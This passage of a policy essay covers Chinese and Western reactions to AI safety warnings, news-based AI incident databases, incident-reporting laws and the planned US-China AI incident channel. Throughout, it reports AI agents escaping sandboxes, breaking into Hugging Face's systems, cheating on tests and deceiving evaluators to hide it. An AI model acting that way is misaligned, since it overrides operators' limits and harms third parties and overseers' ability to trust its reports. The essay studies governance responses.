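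Westerners of differing politics also accuse Anthropic of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but does not want the company winning it to set the speed. The Daily Wire, an American conservative site, suspects Anthropic of wanting a "regulatory thicket" that only Anthropic can get through. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making the case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in his own company. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University similarly told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes Trump's side and makes the opposite complaint about the same essay, that its plan would help China.

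Global Times collected several such criticisms, so it did not have to make the charge alone. It attributed at least one of them carelessly, reporting that The Atlantic "raised similar questions" about Amodei when the sentences it quotes are the magazine's descriptions of what sceptics think.

### Four Western essays in Chinese

Coverage of an earlier essay by Amodei had been very different. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. The next day AI Era, the large WeChat account, published an earnest summary and called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

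AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) presents a study of such coverage by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. The fellow collected 61 mainland sources that discuss four Western essays:

- "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to stay dominant through a government project like the one that built the atomic bomb (13 sources)
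- "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that states may deter one another from building superintelligence (6 sources)
- "AI 2027" by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who imagine a race between America and China (more than 20 sources)
- Amodei's January essay (more than 20 sources)

About 85 percent of the sources took no position on the essays' claims. Only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027", where the race is the plot and so is hard to leave out, but 18 percent for Amodei's essay.

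Some editors removed or reworded specific references to China. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party. A headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" without the events involving China. The fellow thinks editors mostly made these changes on their own initiative, because the originals are freely accessible in China and some sources do discuss the passages about China. Editors may also have made them because their readers care more about new technology than about geopolitics.

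The fellow calls the coverage sympathetic, but a neutral summary may reflect agreement, indifference or a wish to publish first. Because every source in the sample discusses one of the essays, the study cannot show how many outlets ignored them. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, a decent audience for long essays about technology but a small one by Chinese standards.

The study is good evidence that commercial outlets passed on American warnings about AI without mocking them. State outlets mostly didn't cover the essays, though The Paper picked up two and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. Amodei believes both that AI may escape human control and that America must stay ahead of China. In January, many Chinese readers saw only the warning about control, so they missed his position on China. In September, Global Times reported that position and treated the warning as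 a pretext.

The cuts may also explain some of the shock that followed. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) describes a conversation in Seoul last summer with a well-travelled Chinese man who had spent years around AI research. She told him that Amodei wants export controls because he believes in democracy and thinks AI will determine which countries are powerful. He found this almost too simple to believe.

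The fellow concluded in May that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about very powerful AI. By September, the state had a clear position on Anthropic, and many Chinese technologists had independently turned against the company. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a personal blog post that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The post went viral, and the commercial outlets Huxiu and 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered it sympathetically.

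But Liu takes the power of AI seriously. He expects it to match or surpass his own specialised programming within six months to a year, and says he keeps working only because other companies would build it anyway. He objects to who will own it. The state editorials, the neutral summaries on WeChat and Liu's despair do not form a single Chinese narrative, although one reader could see all three in their feed in the same year.

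### The party journal's own warning

On 16 November Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the name Qing Yuan. The essay describes fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms whose misjudgements could quickly escalate a conflict. It finds it "even more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of breaking free from human constraints. It warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that humans did not intend, which could threaten human survival.

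If an American executive had written this in September, Global Times might well have called it fearmongering. Qing Yuan does not say which models have shown such signs or cite any evidence, whereas Amodei at least pointed to a specific incident.

Qing Yuan also repeats the political complaint that "individual countries", an obvious reference to the United States, have treated everything about AI as a security matter, imposed repeated export controls and formed exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan argues that this has damaged trust so badly that the major powers can hardly cooperate on military AI or joint risk assessment, and proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That might build some trust, but it is a slow way to deal with a threat to human survival, and none of these projects would help anyone detect an AI agent leaving its sandbox.

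On 27 November Qiushi's website published a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). It keeps the passage about human survival but not the complaint about export controls, which is in the essay's second part. The website reprinted only the first part and linked to the rest, so the omission probably wasn't meant as a signal.

ChinaTalk cites the analyst Kyle Chan, who compares AI safety in China to climate policy a decade ago and expects Beijing to take serious action only when it sees a problem at home. The Qiushi essay could be an early sign of that change. It could also be useful material for diplomats who want China to help write the rules. One essay is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

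### Culture or politics

Lily Kuo of the New York Times gives a largely cultural explanation for Chinese scepticism in an article that The Straits Times republished as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). She writes that people in Silicon Valley fear a machine that nobody can stop, whereas in Beijing the answer could be to switch it off, black out the internet and round up those responsible. According to The Straits Times' summary, Chinese culture treats AI as part of nature and does not share the West's apocalyptic fears.

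The national freeze on robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage gives some basis for confidence in the state. But shutting systems down works better for robotaxis than for agents. OpenAI controlled its own computers and still went days without noticing what its agents were doing. The Chinese government cannot turn off an open-weight model once it is on thousands of computers abroad.

Chinese officials do not seem to rely on pulling the plug either. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), a 2024 Chinese safety framework already addressed "loss of control", and a 2025 version expanded on it. The authorities have since been turning these principles into rules for AI agents. Ordinary readers can be apocalyptic too. One user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, quoted by the GovAI fellow, compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner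 while the front of their car is already over a cliff.

Zhang's explanation is mainly political. She writes that analysts in Beijing study American companies' balance sheets and opinion polls for signs of a coordinated plot against China, so they underestimate how sincerely people like Amodei believe what they write. This fits the timing better than a cultural explanation does, because cultural attitudes to machines change slowly and Global Times went from relaying Anthropic's warnings to denouncing them in four days. The Fudan article on the Pentagon dispute was also much more favorable to Anthropic than state media coverage was after the company's paper on China in May.

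The political explanation has its own weakness in that it can fit almost anything. Hostility in September looks like resentment of export controls, and Qiushi's alarm in November looks like a bid for influence. The explanation is also partly cultural, since Zhang traces the analysts' suspicion to habits of thought from the Maoist decades. Culture may still explain why people who never read Global Times find doomsday warnings remote.

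If politics matters more, Chinese media should react more calmly to the same danger when whoever warns of it has not asked for chip controls. Science and Technology Daily's sober article on the Hugging Face break-in, published a day before Yuyuan Tantian's attack on Anthropic, fits that prediction.

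## Incident reporting rules and databases built from news

Researchers and officials who want to count AI failures mostly count news reports of them. The two best-known public incident databases work this way, so a failure that no journalist covers is likely to be missing from both. Governments have begun to order companies to report failures directly. But lawmakers wrote each rule for a different kind of event, and few of the rules would clearly have required a report on the break-in at Hugging Face or the robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan.

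### How a news story becomes an incident

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies, runs the AI Incidents Monitor. It uses a commercial news service, Event Registry, which the OECD says processes more than 150,000 English-language articles a day. Software searches these for events in which an AI system caused harm or could plausibly have done so, and groups articles about the same event. A language model then writes a summary and adds labels, such as the industry and the kind of harm. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only some of the incidents that happen worldwide.

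Automation lets the monitor cover a lot of news, but it also produces mistakes that an editor might catch, like those in its summaries of the Kimi K3 and Wuhan cases.

The AI Incident Database depends more on people. A non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative runs it, and anyone can send in a link. Editors decide whether the article describes an "alleged harm or near harm" involving an AI system, and whether the event already has an entry. One incident can have many articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* draws on 2,724 articles about 529 of the database's incidents from 2017 to mid-2023, about five for each incident.

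Editors can accept an article in Chinese, but somebody has to find it and submit it. AI failures in China are therefore most likely to reach either database through Reuters or Bloomberg, or through Chinese outlets that publish in English, such as Yicai, Caixin Global and Global Times. English coverage was enough for the Tongling crash, which all of these outlets except Caixin Global are known to have covered within days. For a less famous failure, the only English account may come from a Chinese state outlet that writes for foreign readers.

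No reliable count of the Chinese incidents in either database appears to exist. Anyone counting them would first have to decide what makes an incident Chinese. The K3 case, which involved a Chinese model, an American tester and British software, could be assigned to any of the three countries.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from outlets in 27 countries. American outlets supplied 18,399 of them and Chinese outlets 549, or 1.3 percent. Ireland, with about five million people, supplied 1,320. A database that drew on the same outlets would start with more than 30 American articles for every Chinese one.

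### What goes missing

Suppose two hypothetical countries each have 100 AI failures in a year. In the open country, 60 become news and 50 of those are reported in English. In the closed country, 40 become news, censors remove 10 of them, and English-language outlets report 10 of the remaining 30. A database built from every English-language article would list 50 incidents for the open country and 10 for the closed one. A reader who took these counts as failure rates would wrongly conclude that AI was five times as dangerous in the open country.

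The AI Incident Database keeps the text of the reports it accepts, so an entry can outlast an article that censors later delete. If censors delete the article before anyone submits it, the database has no entry and no sign that one is missing.

Failures can also stay out of the record without any censorship. Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek published accounts of their agents' misbehaviour, but in technical papers that few reporters read. Chinese developers also publish little about their safety tests, which gives reporters less to ask about. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), and just nine had results at or before launch. The companies may have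 run tests privately, and a safety test is not an incident report, so these figures measure how much companies disclose, not how often their models fail.

Both databases try to group all the articles about one event into a single entry, so a hundred stories about a Tesla crash should count once. Heavy coverage can still raise the count, because a widely reported failure is more likely to be recorded and grouping software may mistake a story about a later lawsuit, hearing or law for a new event. Disclosure has a similar effect because it prolongs coverage. OpenAI's long reports gave journalists weeks of material about its agents, while Baidu's silence left them with little to add after the first few days in Wuhan.

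Official statistics can have the same bias. The American road-safety agency NHTSA collects crash reports from companies that make or run automated vehicles, and warns against using them to rank companies. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit data after every collision will learn of more crashes, and so report more, than one that waits for customers to complain, even if its cars are safer. The number of crashes also has to be divided by a measure such as miles driven to show which cars crash more often.

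### News as a measure of risk

Allaham and colleagues still think news can improve risk assessments. Companies tend to look for risks that are fairly easy to fix, and experts can miss harms outside their own experience. Journalists are more independent of the companies and can talk to the people affected.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* tested the idea on articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, but not China. The study began with 921,057 links, and 31,252 articles remained after its three researchers filtered out sites that only collect news or press releases and lost many more articles to paywalls and dead links. GPT-4o found negative effects of AI in 12,385 of the remaining articles and sorted the effects into seven kinds of risk.

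Outlets in different countries emphasised different dangers. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles but only 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. The share of articles covering deliberate misuse ranged from 31.1 percent in the United States to 38.6 percent in Australia. System failures and limitations, the category closest to accidents, appeared in about a fifth of American and Israeli articles.

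In this category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI that might wipe out humanity. An official who only counted the stories would miss that difference.

The larger study of 27 countries included China, but it shows very little about Chinese coverage. It gives its results by region, and Chinese outlets supplied only about 5 percent of the Asian articles, compared with 48 percent from Indian outlets. All the articles were in English. The 41 search terms included "driverless car" and "chatbot" but not "driver assistance" or "robotaxi".

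Allaham and colleagues also dropped several kinds of risk from that analysis because GPT-4o did not recognise them reliably. One was "system and operational risks", which includes safety failures and disrupted services. The model found only 49 percent of the examples that human readers had put in this category. As a result, the 27-country study does not measure how Chinese media cover failures, and the six-country study, which does measure coverage of failures, leaves out China.

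Both studies recommend using news to supplement other evidence, and warn that their samples leave out paywalled outlets and other languages. This advice is sensible for a regulator in London who wants to know what worries people in India, but it would be a mistake to use either sample to decide whether AI fails more often in China or in the West.

### Who must report what

Mandatory reports could make up for some of this, because a company has to file them whether or not a journalist calls.

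The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report "serious incidents". This duty has little practical effect yet because the EU has postponed its deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report since August 2025, and the EU gained the power to enforce its rules on such models a year later (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*). A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds exact deadlines for reporting.

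California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning those trained with an enormous amount of computing power, and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
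- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but has a shorter reporting deadline. The version the legislature first passed had a lower threshold and would have counted some cases in which a model acted on its own, even if no one was hurt.

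NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in 2021 and last relaxed it in June 2025. The order covers cars whose driver assistance or automated driving was on within 30 seconds of a crash.

China has no general law on reporting AI failures. Its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to anyone who runs a network in China. They cover faults and defects as well as attacks, but only above certain thresholds, such as losses of more than 5 million yuan or a leak of over a million people's data. Rules from 2021 for road tests of automated vehicles require companies to report serious accidents.

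The newest Chinese document is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026. It updates what Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, called a standards roadmap. The framework is not legally binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, told the state broadcaster that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* ["News 1+1: AI safety governance, upgraded again!"], 2026). Inspectors may therefore view a company less favorably if it ignores the framework.

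| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | National authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | No general duty to publish |
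| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident involving the model | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No general duty to publish |
| California SB 53 | Any of the four critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |
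| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly report by the office |
| US crash-reporting order | Crash with automation on shortly before | NHTSA | 5 days if serious; monthly for minor crashes of driverless cars | Individual reports, with some details removed |
| China's cybersecurity measures | Attack, fault or other event above a set threshold | Provincial cyberspace authority; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | No general duty to publish |
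| China's road-test rules | Death, serious injury or a badly damaged vehicle | Local authorities, who inform three ministries | 24 hours; the authorities have 3 more working days | No general duty to publish |
| China's Framework 3.0 | No binding trigger | Nobody | None | The framework itself |

China has the fastest deadlines, but the reports go to officials. Of these rules, only the American crash order routinely makes records of individual incidents public.

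### The Hugging Face break-in under each rule

Two facts matter most for these rules: OpenAI's agents hurt nobody physically, and OpenAI discovered its responsibility on 20 July.

The EU's rule for high-risk systems would not have applied, even if it had not been delayed, because the agents were not working as a high-risk product. The duty for general-purpose models fits better. Under the code of practice, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, so OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July. OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report, because the duties apply to models on the market and the model that behaved worst was an unreleased research model. The EU also could not yet enforce the duties in July.

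Most of California's definition does not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The remaining part covers deception. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI discussed the break-in in a brief of 21 September and, according to a Chinese report on Sina, described the system as deceiving its evaluators and trying to cover up cheating. A prosecutor could argue that ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not to provoke deception. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test does not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Both positions are reasonable, so a company could honestly decide that it did not have to report the break-in, even though it was the most widely reported AI failure of the year.

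If the law applied, the fifteen-day reporting deadline, counted from 20 July, was 4 August, and OpenAI disclosed the incident long before that. But its staff had already seen similar behaviour after an alert on 27 June. If that behaviour counted as a critical safety incident, the deadline was 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face. A report then might have prompted someone outside OpenAI to ask why the tests were still running.

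New York's deadline would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. The American crash order and China's road-test rules do not apply to the case.

By contrast, China's cybersecurity measures would have given a Chinese company with large enough losses four hours to tell the provincial authority. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until more than a week after the break-in began. A four-hour report would therefore have described an intrusion by an unknown attacker, and officials might have filed it as ordinary hacking. The measures also require a fuller report, with an analysis of the cause, within 30 days after the operator has dealt with the incident, and by then the victim could have named OpenAI.

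A private scheme comes closest to covering the break-in. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose 120-plus members include Nvidia and Cisco, introduced the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that members must disclose unauthorised access to outside systems by their AI, including near misses, and preserve the agents' records. They must also report any agent that keeps probing a target after its operators suspect something is wrong, much like what happened at OpenAI in June and July. But the scheme came a month too late for the break-in, and it binds only companies that join.

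### The Wuhan stoppage under each rule

The Wuhan stoppage involved at least three collisions, but police reported no injuries.

The California and New York laws would not have applied to the disruption in Wuhan, because robotaxi software is not a frontier model. The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate laws on vehicle approval. Even if its incident rule had covered robotaxis, the disruption would have had to be "serious and irreversible", and Wuhan's traffic was moving again by the next day.

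If the American crash order had applied in Wuhan, Baidu would not have had to report a robotaxi that stopped in a fast lane without a collision, because the order covers only crashes. It would probably have had to report the rear-end collisions, within five days if someone needed hospital treatment, or in a monthly report if the only harm was significant damage to the cars. The federal database would then have listed three minor crashes in Wuhan, but not the hundred cars that stopped. For the same reason, it leaves out the Waymo cars that blocked junctions in San Francisco.

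Baidu may have had to report the stoppage under China's cybersecurity measures, which cover software and hardware faults. Whether it did depends on its losses and on how officials classify a robotaxi network. It is less certain that the road-test rules applied, because they require a report only after a serious injury or bad damage to a vehicle. In either case, Wuhan's police knew about the stoppage within minutes.

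If Baidu filed the follow-up report that the cybersecurity measures require, Chinese officials have known for months why the cars stopped. They could then have based the national review of robotaxis on that explanation while newspapers were still printing guesses about the cloud. Nobody outside Baidu and the government can tell whether this happened, and neither incident database could include a confidential report.

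### One form for different failures

In February 2025 the OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents. It has 29 items in eight groups, and only a few are compulsory. The items cover what happened and when, who suffered what kind of harm, how serious it was, and what the system was supposed to do. Governments can add their own questions. The European Commission has said it wants its incident rules to be compatible with the OECD's work. China is not an OECD member, but its regulators could still use the format.

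The two failures show how useful the form could be. Someone could fill in almost every item for the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's reports. For Wuhan, the date, place and harm would be easy to fill in, but the items about the system and its malfunction would be nearly empty. Readers could see at a glance what Baidu had not explained, whereas a paragraph of expert speculation in a newspaper article can hide such a gap.

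But a common form does not settle what counts as an incident. The OECD's definition of AI incidents includes violations of human rights and harm to communities, so a faked pornographic video can appear in the same list as a fatal crash. The AI Incident Database also accepts scams that use cloned voices. These harms are real, but the software that made the video or the voice probably worked as its user wanted, and better sandboxes or brakes would not have prevented them.

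Chinese documents combine even more kinds of risk. National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers invented answers, illegal content, cyberattacks, injuries caused by robots and emotional dependence on machines. It also lists export controls by "individual countries" as a supply-chain risk. Under this framework, an American decision to stop selling chips can count as an AI safety risk, though no American regulator would call it an AI incident.

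The guide to China's cybersecurity measures uses the spread of illegal content to judge how serious some incidents are. If hackers alter a website, for example, the severity depends partly on how many people see or share what they post. Illegal content can include both fraud and criticism of the Party, so a Western regulator who received a report of such an incident would not know whether it described a failure of a safety system or of censorship.

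Translation adds to the confusion. China's national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, uses *anquan* twice in its title. The English version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), uses "security" in the first half of the title and "safety" in the second ("Basic Safety Requirements"). Both translations are correct, but an English reader might think they refer to two different subjects.

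Regulators' records also depend on which rules they enforce. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tougher enforcement largely to the requirement to label AI-generated content and to new rules for particular industries. Mills reports that regulators punished the video and image apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. A long list of Chinese enforcement cases from 2026 could therefore contain few accidents.

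Despite this, Framework 3.0 describes both example failures quite well without naming them. In it, National Technical Committee 260 cites industry reports of models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and intruded into real external systems. The committee also warns that a fault can spread through a group of machines and paralyse all of them. The document includes an English version, which Thorbecke thinks is clearly meant for Western readers. Chinese and Western engineers would readily agree that these two events were failures.

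A comparison could start from that agreement and leave out disputed categories. Regulators could mark each report as an accident, an attack or harmful content, and compare only the accidents and those attacks that an AI system carried out against its operators' wishes. They would still disagree about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Requiring reports only after deaths would produce very few about agents, while requiring one for every failed command would produce more than officials could handle. Including near misses, as the Open Secure AI Alliance does, would at least have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in June.

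Industry groups might do some of this before governments do. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("The main points of AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0"), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance proposed that industry bodies pass incidents and warnings on to users and security companies. The proposal is similar to the American-led alliance's idea. Neither plan is known to include sending reports to the other country, and companies may hesitate to tell foreign competitors about their mistakes. The groups could start with incidents that are already public, such as the misbehaviour described in DeepSeek's paper, which only needs to be recorded in a form that engineers in both countries can search.

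## The US-China channel for AI incidents

Under these rules, companies report AI failures to their own country's authorities. None of the rules, American or Chinese, is known to require those authorities to inform the other country. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel to share this information. They have published one sentence about it, and by early December neither appeared to have announced that it was working.

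### From Geneva to Manhattan

The US and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, during Biden's presidency. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the talks a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, helped lead the American team. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to value the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

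Later that year Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

Trump's officials showed little interest in reviving it until Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that officials were quietly discussing an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The first meeting came four months later. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China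 reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected it to settle basic terms at most, such as what counts as a frontier model.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bessent as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency". The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing has pressed for years to reopen them. China still accepted the channel within a week.

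### One sentence and two names

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on the evening of 25 September, announced an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same sentence the next day, but with "AI incidents" instead of "SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference is harmless as long as everyone remembers that SI and AI mean the same thing. But hardly anybody would call a stalled robotaxi a superintelligence, so an official who preferred not to report such an incident could argue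 that it doesn't involve SI.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. Either country would be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents "involving its models", in the summary by Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. These statements still leave open most of what an official on duty would need to know:

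- Which incidents require a message? In September Bessent spoke of national security, in November of "serious" incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face was certainly serious, but an attack by one American company's agents on another might not have counted as a security matter for China.
- Whose incident is it? "Its models" is clear for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. If a criminal in a third country downloads Kimi K3 and attacks a hospital, China may have no more information than anyone else.
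- Who operates the line? A finance minister and a vice-premier for the economy negotiated it, and neither investigates computer failures. In the earlier Chinese delegation the foreign ministry led, with at least four other agencies in support, including the industry ministry and the internet regulator.
- How fast must the other side reply? "Promptly" describes the alert, and nobody has published a deadline for an answer.
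- Must companies supply the facts? If Washington learned of a failure only through California's fifteen-day reports, a line that carried messages in minutes could still be two weeks late.

### What each side told the public

Bessent called the New York talks "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)), and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang called them "not bad". Xinhua's report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Stanciuc noted that Xinhua's readout listed AI among the topics without mentioning the American proposal. Beijing had not yet accepted the proposal, so caution is enough to explain the omission. Once the two sides had agreed, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced both the dialogue and the channel in a few lines.

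The channel was a small part of both countries' accounts of the summit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) opened its account of the last day with the presidents drinking tea. The White House statement also covered coal, tariffs and fentanyl. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement "light on details". What the White House published about the channel was equally light on details.

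Coverage of Bessent's November speech differed more. Reuters' report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), led with his warning that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Xinhua's report, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), included the friendship between the presidents and the plan for an AI dialogue, but left out the warning and the incident channel. Xinhua may have left out the channel because it exists for when things go wrong, which doesn't fit an article about friendship. Secrecy is a less likely reason, since Xinhua had already announced the channel in September. These Xinhua reports were in English, and the Chinese-language coverage may have differed.

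Outside China, headlines often made Xi look like the more careful leader. In Singapore, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took its title from a phrase of Xi's and contrasted his position with Trump's resistance to curbs. In November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) drew the same contrast. This was a fair account of what the two men said. Trump had called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy", and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

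The contrast is a weaker guide to policy, since it was Trump's government that publicly proposed the incident channel. "Under human control" also commits China to very little, because it does not specify which humans must be able to stop which systems, or how anyone else could check that they can. At the White House, Xi spoke of guarding against "misuse or malicious use of AI". That covers a criminal using a chatbot, but OpenAI's agents had no malicious user when they broke into Hugging Face.

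### A reported understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without defining it.

The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC about a more specific result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, includes two versions of it from him. In one, people must always have a part in "any military decisions" made by SI. In the other, neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but could be allowed under the second if a human had ordered the operation.

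The public learned of the understanding from Bessent's interview. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither side had explained how it would work. The understanding is therefore weaker than the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, which was narrower but had been affirmed by both presidents. It also would not have prevented the false report on the Chinese ship, because humans were involved at every stage and believed the chatbot.

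Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he called Chinese models "dangerous". Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

### Crisis lines that went unanswered

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the "patchy track record" of earlier direct lines between the two countries. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

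In a similar case on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said that the American use of force against what Beijing called a civilian airship had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. The phone line worked, but China's leaders were angry, and taking the call might have looked like accepting the American action.

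An AI incident could easily produce the same reaction. If a runaway American AI agent shut down a Chinese port, Beijing would be reluctant to answer the phone just when it badly needed an explanation.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow offers a more hopeful precedent. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in the eastern Mediterranean. President Johnson sent the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, a short message saying that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. The Soviet navy was nearby and might otherwise have thought the flights were hostile.

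Johnson's written message described what the Americans were doing and did not require a conversation. An AI channel could work the same way. If a minister refuses a call, his staff can still read a written notice. But a notice helps only if the country with the information chooses to send it. In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which will depend on the same willingness to share information.

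### Is a modest channel worth having?

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two countries don't have to trust each other before setting up the channel, but only accept that they share some vulnerabilities. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. An official who has exchanged routine messages with a named counterpart in the other capital has some basis for judging the next one.

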